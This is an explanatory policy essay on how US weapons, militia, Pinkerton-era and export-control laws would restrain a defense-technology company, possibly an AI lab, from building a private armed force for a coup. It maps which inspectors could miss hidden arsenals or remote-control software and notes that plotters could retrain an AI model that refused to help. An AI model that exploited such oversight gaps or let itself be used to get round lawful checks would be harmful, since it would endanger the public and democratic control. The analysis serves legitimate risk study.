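The rules for machine guns are stricter. Since 1986, 18 U.S.C. 922(o) has made it a crime to possess or transfer one, except for guns lawfully in private hands before the ban and for people acting under the authority of a federal, state or local government body. The ban applies to corporations as well as individuals, under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, rejected a claim that the ban violates the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms.

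Arms makers can nevertheless build machine guns before anyone orders them. In 2014 ATF ruled that they could keep a stock as long as they later sold it only to government bodies for official use. ATF's *Transferring Machine Guns Between Qualified Licensees* (2026) explains that the military and police need enough machine guns to be available in a war or emergency. A company can therefore lawfully hold a large stock, and an inspector could not tell from the guns alone whether it meant to deliver them.

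Federal law is more lenient about missiles than about machine guns. The 1986 machine gun ban does not cover destructive devices, so a licensed maker can register a missile and keep it. But a separate law forbids private possession of explosive missiles guided to hit aircraft, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. Many states also prohibit civilians from having any destructive devices.

Explosives have their own licensing law, which also covers companies that make them for their own use (U.S. Code, 2013). Explosives made for the military under military regulation are exempt, but ATF says this exemption covers only work under a government contract. A company that made warheads in the hope of winning a contract would therefore have to follow the ordinary rules on licenses and records.

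ATF can also excuse a company making weapons for the federal government from any requirement of the National Firearms Act. Under ATF's *Special exemption*, the company applies by letter and must prove it has a contract. This saves paperwork on weapons that are going to the Army, but the registry may then have no record of them.

### An armed drone from the factory to the Air Force

Suppose a licensed company builds a drone for the Air Force that carries a machine gun and small explosive missiles. The National Firearms Act does not cover the drone while it is in the factory without its weapons. The company must register the gun and the missiles unless ATF has exempted it from doing so. The company may store the gun until the Air Force takes delivery, but using the gun to guard the factory would go beyond the purpose for which ATF allows the company to have it.

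The company needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly the armed drone on a test range. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) gives a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 for each unauthorized flight. Anduril took in that much about every six minutes in 2025, so the threat of prison under the weapons laws matters far more than the fine.

The Air Force might also want to lend the company a machine gun for the tests. Makers must generally register the machine guns they hold, but the federal government does not have to register its own. ATF therefore concluded that makers could not lawfully accept unregistered government machine guns for testing or repair. In May 2026, it proposed to allow this if an agency provides a letter or contract that requires the maker to return the gun.

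After delivery, the company's staff may work on the drone's weapons only with the government's permission. Taking the drone back without permission would be theft as well as a weapons crime. These laws would be harder to apply to a hidden software update that let the company control the drone remotely. Courts accept that people can possess a gun they are not holding if they have the power and intent to control it. Prosecutors could argue that the company possessed a drone on an Air Force base in the same way, or they could rely on laws against computer intrusion.

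After the company builds the drone, the Air Force might also reject it or cancel the contract. Makers must currently destroy or export these leftover weapons unless ATF gives special approval to register them late. In July 2026 ATF proposed letting makers register them within 15 days of learning that the contract no longer covers them. ATF estimated that makers of destructive devices would earn an extra $611.3 million a year by selling the leftover weapons.

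Seventeen state attorneys general oppose the change. Raoul and Campbell (2026) argue in *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* that companies now have a reason to build only what the government ordered, since surplus weapons cost them money, and that they might deliberately build too much if they could sell the surplus. The proposal would put leftover weapons on record, but it would also give a company a lawful way to keep missiles that the military had paid it to develop and then rejected.

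### Software in place of a trigger

Laws on possession mostly do not depend on who fires a weapon, so a company cannot avoid them by making its drones autonomous. It is less clear which autonomous weapons the definitions in these laws cover. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a bump stock, which uses a rifle's recoil to fire it rapidly, does not turn the rifle into a machine gun, because the trigger still functions once for every shot. A court might apply the same reasoning to an ordinary semi-automatic rifle fired by software on a drone. Or it might treat the software's command to open fire as the "function of the trigger," in which case one command could produce many shots and the rifle could count as a machine gun. No court appears to have decided this for a weapon that fires without a human.

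The definition of a destructive device covers explosives, incendiaries, poison gas and large guns. As worded, it excludes lasers and drones that destroy their targets by ramming them. The aviation rule is broader, because it covers anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury. It applies to whoever "operates" the drone, which would probably include a company that launched an autonomous aircraft, even if nobody flew it.

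### State bans on private armies

In 1879 Herman Presser, on horseback and carrying a cavalry sword, led about 400 men with rifles through Chicago. They belonged to the Lehr und Wehr Verein, a society incorporated four years earlier to teach its members law, political economy, gymnastics and military exercises. Illinois had just banned private groups from forming military companies or parading with arms without a license from the governor. A court fined Presser $10, and he appealed.

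The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), writing that military organization and drill "cannot be claimed as a right independent of law." Presser had argued that the society's corporate charter amounted to a license. The Court left that question to the Illinois courts, which had already upheld his conviction.

In 2010, the Court abandoned one part of *Presser*, its statement that the Second Amendment limited only the federal government. But when the Court recognized an individual right to own guns in 2008, it read *Presser* as establishing that the amendment does not prevent bans on private paramilitary groups.

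Every state now prohibits unauthorized militia activity, according to CNAS's *Modernize States’ Legislative Efforts on Unsanctioned Militias While Protecting Constitutional Rights* (2026). Some states ban military drills and parades, while others ban firearms training, often only if the group intends to cause civil disorder. Vermont, Oregon and New Mexico also let officials ask a court to stop the activity. In Brewminate's *The threat from unlawful private militias has evolved*, former staff of a Georgetown University legal institute report that Maine passed a new law after neo-Nazi leaders tried to buy land there for a base.

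These laws have worked against groups that appeared in public. Georgetown's Institute for Constitutional Advocacy and Protection describes in *Addressing Political Violence, Unlawful Paramilitaries, Threats to Democracy, and Gun Violence* the court orders it won against armed groups in Charlottesville, Virginia, and against the New Mexico Civil Guard. But McCord (2021), the institute's director, told Congress that private militias had kept deploying elsewhere despite such victories.

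Most of these laws would be hard to apply to a company with a fleet of armed drones, because legislators wrote them with groups of people in mind. A typical ban requires at least two people and some drill or firearms training. One engineer who programs a hundred drones to fly in formation may meet neither requirement. New Mexico's approach fits drones better, because its officials argued that a private militia illegally takes over the governor's authority over military force, and that argument would also apply to a force of machines.

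### Homestead and the Anti-Pinkerton Act

American companies have had private armed forces before. In 1892 workers at Carnegie's steel mill in Homestead, Pennsylvania, went on strike. According to American Heritage, the manager, Henry Clay Frick, hired 300 armed men from the Pinkerton detective agency at $5 a day each and had them towed up the river on two barges. Strikers on the bank exchanged fire with them, and several people died.

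Congress wanted to ban the use of Pinkertons as private soldiers but concluded that it lacked the power and left the matter to the states. In 1892 it settled for the Anti-Pinkerton Act, which forbids the federal government to employ the Pinkerton agency or "similar organizations." The House had approved a stronger version that also barred government contracts with companies that used such forces, but the Senate thought it too broad. That version would have barred Anduril from government contracts if it used a private army. Since 1892, courts have interpreted Congress's power over interstate commerce much more broadly, so Congress could probably ban the use of private soldiers today.

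The act's modern meaning comes from a lawsuit over background checks on people seeking government jobs. David Weinberger, a lawyer, claimed that the government could not hire the credit-reporting company Equifax for these checks because the company investigated people much as detectives do. The Fifth Circuit ruled in *United States of America Ex Rel. David P. Weinberger v. Equifax, Inc* (1977) that an organization is "similar" only if it offers quasi-military armed forces for hire, as Pinkerton did in 1892. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Services of quasi-military armed forces* (2026) follows this reading and adds that armed guards alone do not make a company a quasi-military force.

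Under this interpretation, the act permits a lot. Government Executive's *GAO* (2006) reports that government auditors found nothing unlawful in two Army plans to hire armed security in Iraq, one of which specified how many armed vehicles should escort each truck. A standard clause, GSAM's *Prohibition Regarding “Quasi-Military Armed Forces”* (1999), forbids contractors to offer quasi-military armed forces for hire while they work for the government. Neither the act nor the clause covers a company that keeps an armed force for its own use.

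### What armed guards may do

Companies may hire armed guards, and most states require the guards to have licenses and training. Guards may protect people and property, carry ordinary firearms and, in many states, briefly detain someone they catch stealing. They have no general power to search homes, make people obey orders in the street or enforce court judgments. The machine-gun ban applies to them unless a government body has authorized them. Every state also makes it a crime to wear a police uniform to deceive people.

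No general federal law limits how many guards a company may employ. A large, well-armed security department would be legal as long as it did security work. But if its members started training together to seize a government building, state militia laws and federal conspiracy laws would both apply.

### Who would notice

The agencies that might discover a private arsenal each see a different part of a company's business.

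| Who | What they can see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ATF inspectors | A licensed maker's weapons, registrations and explosives records | Weapons that ATF has excused from registration, and hidden software functions |
| Pentagon contract inspectors | Production and finished goods under the contracts they oversee | Weapons the company makes for itself |
| The FAA | Requests to fly armed drones, and flights that people report | Drones in storage |
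| State attorneys general | Public gatherings, complaints, and weapons that police recover | Work inside a closed factory |
| The FBI | What informants, searches and wiretaps uncover | A plot that nobody reports |

ATF can inspect a firearms maker's records and stock without a warrant, but normally only once a year. It has to inspect explosives licensees at least once every three years. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which checks goods before the Pentagon accepts them, has staff in many weapons plants. They are there far more often than ATF inspectors, but their job is to make sure the government gets what it ordered.

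Nobody is specifically assigned to compare everything a company builds with everything it delivers. ATF could find an unregistered missile and contract inspectors could notice a late delivery, but they would have to share their findings to see a pattern. The FBI could put the evidence together if someone gave it a reason to open a case.

State attorneys general rely on the federal registry too. Raoul and Campbell note that in 2023 ATF traced 129 machine guns recovered in Illinois and 40 in Massachusetts. A trace can lead police from a weapon to its owner, but only after the weapon has left the company.

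### Law against someone ready to commit treason

Weapons law makes arming for a coup a crime in itself, though a ten-year sentence for an unregistered missile would hardly deter people already risking life in prison for trying to overthrow the government. Police who find unregistered warheads can arrest the owners immediately, without proving what they planned to do. The U.S. Supreme Court made a related argument in *Presser*, that a state with no power over private military groups could not disperse gatherings "organized for sedition and treason."

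Plotters therefore have to work in secret, which keeps their group small. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each person:

| People who know | Chance of a year without a report |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

The 1% figure is only an illustration. Real plotters would choose people they trusted, and one person's doubts might spread to others. Even so, 300 people would find it very hard to keep a secret that ten could keep for a year.

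Clear rules also make it easier for employees to refuse illegal orders. If an engineer is told to leave ten warheads off the register, the order is illegal whatever the reason, and the engineer could go to prison for obeying it. The engineer can therefore refuse without having to work out whether the chief executive is planning a coup.

These laws work better against a militia than against a defense technology firm. A militia that buys explosives by the ton attracts attention, but a missile maker buys that much every month. Because ATF lets manufacturers keep machine guns for future government sales, a company's preparations could look legal until it refused to deliver the weapons or used them. Its employees might not realize anything was wrong until then.

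AI could weaken these effects further. If ten people with AI could do the work of 300, the chance of a year without a report in the example would rise from 5% to 90%. An AI system might refuse to break the law or alert someone outside the company, as Davidson and colleagues hope. But a thousand copies of the same model would tend to make the same choice, so they might provide little more protection than one employee. A plotter could also test in private whether the model would refuse, and retrain it if so.

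Even if AI did the office work, the company would need explosives, engines and land, and the sellers would still keep records and might ask questions. Inspectors could also count weapons and compare the total with the materials the company had bought, without relying on an employee to come forward. This protection would last until the company could also automate its supply chain, a much larger task than replacing its engineers.

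Government officials could also remove some of these legal obstacles. The machine-gun ban does not apply to people acting under a government body's authority, and the director of ATF can exempt a federal contractor from the National Firearms Act. The director and the FBI both answer to the attorney general. A president who wanted a friendly company to have its own weapons could therefore make much of its arsenal legal.

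State law would be harder for a president to set aside, because the president's pardon power covers only federal crimes. Stewart Rhodes, the leader of the Oath Keepers militia, received an 18-year federal sentence for seditious conspiracy over the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. His group had stored rifles at a hotel in Virginia. President Trump commuted the sentence in January 2025, but he could not have commuted a sentence for a conviction under Virginia law. A state could prosecute the executives of a company that built a private army, though state police might have to arrest them while the federal government was protecting them.

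## What export rules restrain

A company that feared state prosecutors and federal inspectors might try to build its force in another country. US export rules would then require it to get permission before sending American weapons or military know-how abroad. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern exports of military goods, technical data and services. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations govern most other goods, including "dual-use" items with both military and civilian uses.

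ITAR applies to everything on the State Department's US Munitions List. The State Department (2026) regulates the export, re-export, retransfer and temporary import of these items, so the rules still apply to a weapon after its first sale. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains that Commerce keeps a separate control list under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and can require licenses for the items on it. Commerce often lets an item go to a close ally without a license, whereas ITAR requires approval for nearly every country unless an exemption applies. A willful violation of either set of rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

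### Selling an armed drone abroad

Suppose an American company wants to sell $200 million worth of armed autonomous drones to a friendly government outside NATO.

1. The company registers with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. Every American maker of Munitions List items must do this, even if it never exports anything.
2. It classifies the product. Armed drones belong in the list's aircraft category and their missiles in another. If the classification is in doubt, the company can ask the State Department to decide.
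3. It applies for a license. The buyer signs a certificate stating how it will use the drones and promising not to pass them on. The State Department usually asks the Pentagon for its opinion.
4. The State Department notifies Congress of large sales before approving them. For most countries, the long-standing thresholds are $14 million for major defense equipment and $50 million for other military goods and services. Congress then has 30 days to object. NATO members and a few other allies have higher thresholds and a shorter wait.
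5. The company delivers the drones and trains the buyer's crews, under an agreement that specifies what its staff may teach.
6. The buyer needs American consent to give the drones to anyone else or use them for a different purpose.
7. US embassy staff may visit to check that the drones are where they should be.

The company could also sell the drones to the Pentagon, which would resell them to the foreign government. That government would accept similar limits on transferring them to anyone else.

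Congress has never blocked an arms sale through the resolution provided by law, because the president can veto it. Congress also doesn't hear about most sales in advance. The State Department decided about 25,000 ITAR licenses worth $200 billion in fiscal 2026, according to IANS's *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners* (2026). The average is $8 million, and a few very large sales pull it up, so most licenses probably fall well below the thresholds for notifying Congress. Embassy staff check only a few hundred commercial sales a year, or roughly one for every hundred licenses.

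### Software, technical data and training

ITAR covers software made for a military drone as well as the drone itself. The Munitions List includes flight control systems that let drones fly as a swarm or, if they are armed, coordinate their targeting. Sending a foreign buyer an update for such a system is also an export, so the State Department has some control over what an American company does to a foreign customer's weapons after delivery, though it relies on the company to describe the update accurately.

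Technical data means the information someone needs to design, build, operate, repair or modify a weapon. Showing a drawing that contains it to a foreign engineer counts as an export, even in California. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, but not engineers on ordinary work visas.

Export rules would complicate a merger between a frontier lab and a weapons maker. Labs employ many researchers from other countries, and a lab that bought Anduril would have to keep those researchers away from its weapons designs or get licenses for them. Anduril would also have to record who could open which files. Companies keep such records to prevent leaks to foreigners, but they could also help investigators find out who had access to a drone's targeting software before someone tampered with it.

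Under ITAR, a "defense service" includes helping foreigners design, make, repair or use military equipment, and training foreign forces. The rule covers Americans working abroad, even if everything they teach is public. Help can remain controlled after the equipment becomes easier to export. In August 2026 the State Department removed some aircraft fitted with missile defenses from the Munitions List. KPMG (2026) notes that helping a foreign customer repair or operate those defenses may still be a defense service.

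The government has punished companies and individuals for unlicensed services. In 2010 Xe Services, formerly Blackwater, agreed to pay $42 million over hundreds of export violations, including sniper training for Taiwanese police and an unauthorized offer to train troops in southern Sudan. In 2021 three former members of the US military and intelligence agencies agreed to pay about $1.7 million for helping the United Arab Emirates hack computers without a license. None of the three went to prison, but such penalties might still deter a company that wants more government contracts.

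The State Department (2024) proposed a clearer definition of defense services and additions to the Munitions List. Commerce proposed companion rules that would have restricted some exports of facial recognition technology capable of mass surveillance, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Surveillance software for police can otherwise fall outside ITAR even when it helps a foreign government make arrests.

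### American owners with weapons at home

Export rules govern transfers to foreign people and places, so they do little about Americans who keep American weapons in the United States. Anduril would need no export license to store a hundred finished Fury drones in Ohio. Executives could use such drones against their own government without exporting them.

| What an American weapons maker does | What ITAR requires |
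|---|---|
| Keeps finished drones in an American warehouse | Registration as a manufacturer, but no license |
| Sells itself to an American AI lab | Notice to the State Department within five days after the sale |
| Sells control to a foreign investor | Notice at least 60 days before the sale |
| Shows a drone's design to a foreign engineer in Ohio | A license or an exemption |
| Moves drones to its own subsidiary overseas | A license or an exemption |
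| Sends staff to train foreign fighters | Approval, even if the training uses only public information |

Officials receive notice of a foreign purchase in time to act, and the government can separately review the foreign investment. They receive notice of an American purchase only after the deal, and that notice does not give the State Department a veto. The notice is still useful because Anduril and Shield AI publish little about who controls them. The companies must also report new directors and senior officers, so officials could see if people from one AI lab were taking over several weapons makers, though export officials have no particular reason to look for that pattern.

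Companies must also disclose certain political contributions and commissions connected with foreign arms sales. In June 2026 the State Department (2026) proposed simplifying these reports. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, companies would report once a year instead of sale by sale, and the reporting thresholds would rise for the first time since 1993. The rule covers payments to foreign politicians and officials, so the reports don't record an executive's gifts to American politicians or officials.

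Export rules protect most against a company that tries to build or train a force abroad. The company would need approval to send weapons, designs or American instructors, and the State Department could refuse without proving that anyone intended a coup. A group could avoid some of the rules by using foreign engineers and parts, but it would then lose much of the advantage of controlling an American defense technology firm.

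The licensing system also gives the executive branch power over the firms. As a company's foreign sales grow, a delayed license can cost it more, and officials could use delays to punish an executive who had criticized the president. There is no public evidence that they have done this to a defense technology firm. A president could also speed up approvals for a favored company, although the company would still need a foreign government willing to host it.

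### Anduril's venture in the United Arab Emirates

Anduril's plan to make drones in the UAE shows how much a host government can gain from such a venture. In November 2025 the company announced a joint venture with EDGE Group, the UAE's state-owned arms conglomerate, to make autonomous systems. The UAE ordered 50 Omen drones, which take off vertically and fly like airplanes. According to Breaking Defense (2025), EDGE plans to spend $200 million on manufacturing, on top of the $850 million that Anduril says it has spent on the drone. An EDGE factory will very likely build the drones, and the companies want full production by the end of 2028.

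*EDGE and Anduril to launch joint venture in UAE*, published by Defence Industry Europe, reported that the venture was awaiting final approval from both governments when the companies announced it. In their own statement, carried by Zawya, the companies said only that their activities "may require" approval. The difference could matter because an agreement to form a company does not entitle it to receive every design or component it later needs.

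Which export rules apply to Omen depends on which of its parts are military. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, reports that the basic airframe and the core of Anduril's Lattice software count as non-military items, and that only the equipment the drone carries contains sensitive technology. If that is right, Commerce would regulate most of the drone and ITAR would apply to the military equipment. But the State Department decides what belongs on the Munitions List, even if a company calls its product dual-use. Software that could coordinate an armed swarm might qualify.

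Middle East Online's *US, UAE arms form joint venture to develop Omen drones* reports that the UAE also wants to sell the drones to other countries. Under ITAR, a controlled American component generally stays controlled inside a foreign product. If an Omen contained a controlled American sensor, the UAE would need American permission to sell that drone, even though its own factory had built it. The Commerce Department's rules are usually looser and often don't apply to foreign products with a small proportion of American content.

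Limits on resale work only if the buyer complies. In 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and its partners in Yemen, including the UAE, had passed American-made armored vehicles to local militias, in breach of their agreements with Washington. The UAE denied violating its agreements. The United States kept selling weapons to both countries, which shows how reluctant it can be to penalize an important ally.

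The arrangement does more to arm the UAE than to arm Anduril. The UAE will own the 50 drones it ordered, and its state company will probably own the factory. An American executive who tried to keep the drones would have to defy the UAE government, whose soldiers would be nearby. Anduril gains a factory partner, a customer and possibly a place to make systems for the whole region. The National (2025) reports that Anduril could also build some of the venture's products in the United States for American customers.

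### Australia, Taiwan and Shield AI's partners

Anduril and the Australian government shared the cost of developing Ghost Shark, a large underwater drone, and in September 2025 Australia agreed to spend A$1.7 billion on dozens of them over five years. Anduril builds the drones in Australia, and the Australian navy owns and operates them. The work gives Anduril factory space and skilled staff outside the United States, though the Australian government is the only buyer.

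Anduril may also need fewer licenses there. On December 30, 2025, the State Department finalized an ITAR exemption for trade among Australia, Britain and the United States, which had begun under an interim rule in 2024 (DLA Piper, *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption*, 2026). Only approved organizations in the three countries can use the exemption, and technologies on an excluded list still require licenses. That list would exclude about 18% of license requests for Australia and Britain from the exemption, according to PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*.

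The exemption removes the license requirement but keeps the limits on who may receive the technology, so a company could not use it to arm an unapproved private group in Australia. But officials would lose the chance to examine each shipment in advance. The State Department (2025) separately exempted certain activities involving underwater drones from licensing, another sign that regulators are adapting the rules to the products these firms make.

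Taiwan buys weapons from Anduril and wants to make some of them itself. In June 2024 the State Department approved a possible sale of up to 291 Altius attack drones and related equipment for about $300 million. The Pentagon manages such sales to Taiwan's military. In 2025 Taiwan's main military research institute announced plans to produce the Barracuda-500 missile with Anduril, using a local supply chain. If China blockaded the island, Taiwan could keep making missiles without American shipments. But Taiwan would still need American permission to use Anduril's designs, and officials in Washington could refuse to approve later improvements.

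Shield AI has arranged for an Indian company, JSW, to manufacture its V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically. India's armed forces are the main intended customer, and JSW said in 2024 that it would invest $90 million in the project. An American firm can help run such a factory only within the terms of its export approvals. India wants easier access to American technology. IANS reports that President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised in February 2025 to review arms-transfer rules, but the State Department did not name India when it announced faster licensing in November 2026.

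In all these countries a government buys or hosts the weapons, so the ventures give American firms industrial capacity abroad but not armed forces of their own. The danger to Americans would be greater if a host government decided to help a private group. The US government could then treat the threat as coming from a foreign power and respond with its military and intelligence agencies.

### Large drones and the missile agreement

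The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement from 1987 that now has 35 member countries. It was meant to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but it also covers drones. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports in its strictest category, which includes systems able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*.

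In 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat some large drones as part of the less restricted category if they flew slower than 800 kilometers an hour. The Biden administration kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. On September 15, 2025, the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The National Law Review describes this as a departure from how the United States had long applied the Missile Technology Control Regime to large drones that can carry weapons.

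The new reading of the rules gave drone makers a larger market. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that it would make products from General Atomics, Kratos and Anduril easier to sell abroad and would allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. The Reaper was already slow enough to qualify for the 2020 exception, so that sale probably depended at least as much on politics as on the rule change. The new reading may matter more for fast jets such as Anduril's Fury, if they can carry enough weight to fall into the strictest category.

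The agreement restricts some new weapons, such as the Barracuda-500, less than others because they carry small payloads. The Barracuda-500 can fly more than 900 kilometers but carries only about 45 kilograms, less than a tenth of the payload threshold for the strictest category. A country could buy hundreds of these missiles without facing the presumption of denial. The agreement was written with a single nuclear-armed missile in mind, while the military value of cheap autonomous weapons comes largely from their numbers.

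Supporters of the change say the old policy sent customers to America's competitors. The Washington Institute (2025) argued that a looser reading would help the United States compete in a crowded arms market, but noted that the administration had not made clear which drones it would sell and to whom. In *How Washington's drone policy is catching up to reality*, Dent and Rumley also call for new standards and stronger safeguards to accompany the looser reading.

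Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* contrasts the possible sale to Saudi Arabia with Washington's reluctance to give Ukraine large drones because it fears an enemy might capture the technology. The same concern applies to any buyer that might lose or resell a drone. Russia also belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which nobody can enforce. If the United States reads the rules loosely, it will be harder to object if Russia does the same.

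### The argument over faster approvals

President Trump has made arms exports a larger part of industrial policy. In April 2025 he ordered officials to speed up foreign sales and propose higher thresholds for notifying Congress. Another order, issued on February 6, 2026, builds on the one from April, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026). JD Supra's *New Executive Order, ‘Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy’* notes that the 2026 order does not amend the Arms Export Control Act, so the basic licensing requirements remain.

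In November 2026 the State Department announced the results of a 90-day effort to rewrite its rules. It wants to decide license applications within 50 days where practicable, down from 60, and to presume approval for certain complete applications, though even a complete application would not be approved automatically after 50 days. It also wants to shorten the Munitions List so that ITAR focuses on technology that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage. Items removed under an October proposal would still be controlled, but by the Commerce Department.

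The department also plans a general license that would approve some transfers to trusted governments in advance. *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reported on December 3 that officials were still working out how to create it. They have not said which countries or weapons will qualify. A general license would make it harder for officials to delay a company's sale for political reasons, but it would also remove a review in which someone might notice an unusual transfer.

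The administration argues that foreign orders keep American production lines open and lower the price of each weapon for US forces. A company such as Anduril has another reason to want quick export decisions: it often spends its own money on a product before anyone orders it. Its executive chairman, Trae Stephens, said when announcing the UAE venture that defense innovation should be measured by how fast ideas become usable capability. Speed can also help an ally facing an immediate threat. Yet Defense News' *‘America First’ weapons-sales policy favors arming Taiwan quickly* (2026) reports that experts did not expect the February order to change the odds of American forces defending Taiwan.

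The Stimson Center, a foreign policy research institute, argues that the February order puts commercial goals ahead of strategic ones. A second Stimson analysis warns that this could weaken the principle that security partnerships should serve long-term American interests. A weapon can stay in service for decades, outlasting both the jobs that justified its sale and the friendly government that bought it. Critics of the order do not necessarily object to faster paperwork.

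Faster exports could also reduce the US government's leverage over its suppliers, because a company with many foreign customers can better survive losing the Pentagon's business. However, the company would still need export approvals to keep supplying those customers.

### Exporting an AI model

A frontier lab's most valuable asset is a file of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Someone can copy that file to another country within hours. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones. The license requirement would therefore have narrowed as downloadable models improved.

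The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that this non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. Commerce formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the special category for model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the government had never enforced the rule.

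The November rule restricts computing power instead. It requires a license for advanced chips when the exporter knows that an overseas data center will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. The rule could slow a Chinese company training a large model in Malaysia, but it would not affect an American lab that kept its chips in the United States.

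A foreign customer can also use a model without receiving its weights. Commerce has long held that letting foreigners use commercial software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the new rule narrows this position but does not overturn it. If the customer were a foreign army using the model to operate weapons, the lab might be providing a defense service under ITAR. The State Department would have to decide how far rules written for human instructors apply to advice from a model.

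U.S. export rules no longer include a license requirement written specifically for sending a lab's best AI model to a friendly country. Commerce can still restrict exports to particular countries, companies and military users, and ITAR could apply to a model built specifically for a weapon or trained to reveal weapons designs. But a general-purpose model might be able to design drones, write their software and plan their attacks without being on the Munitions List, which would make it easier to export than a single armed drone.
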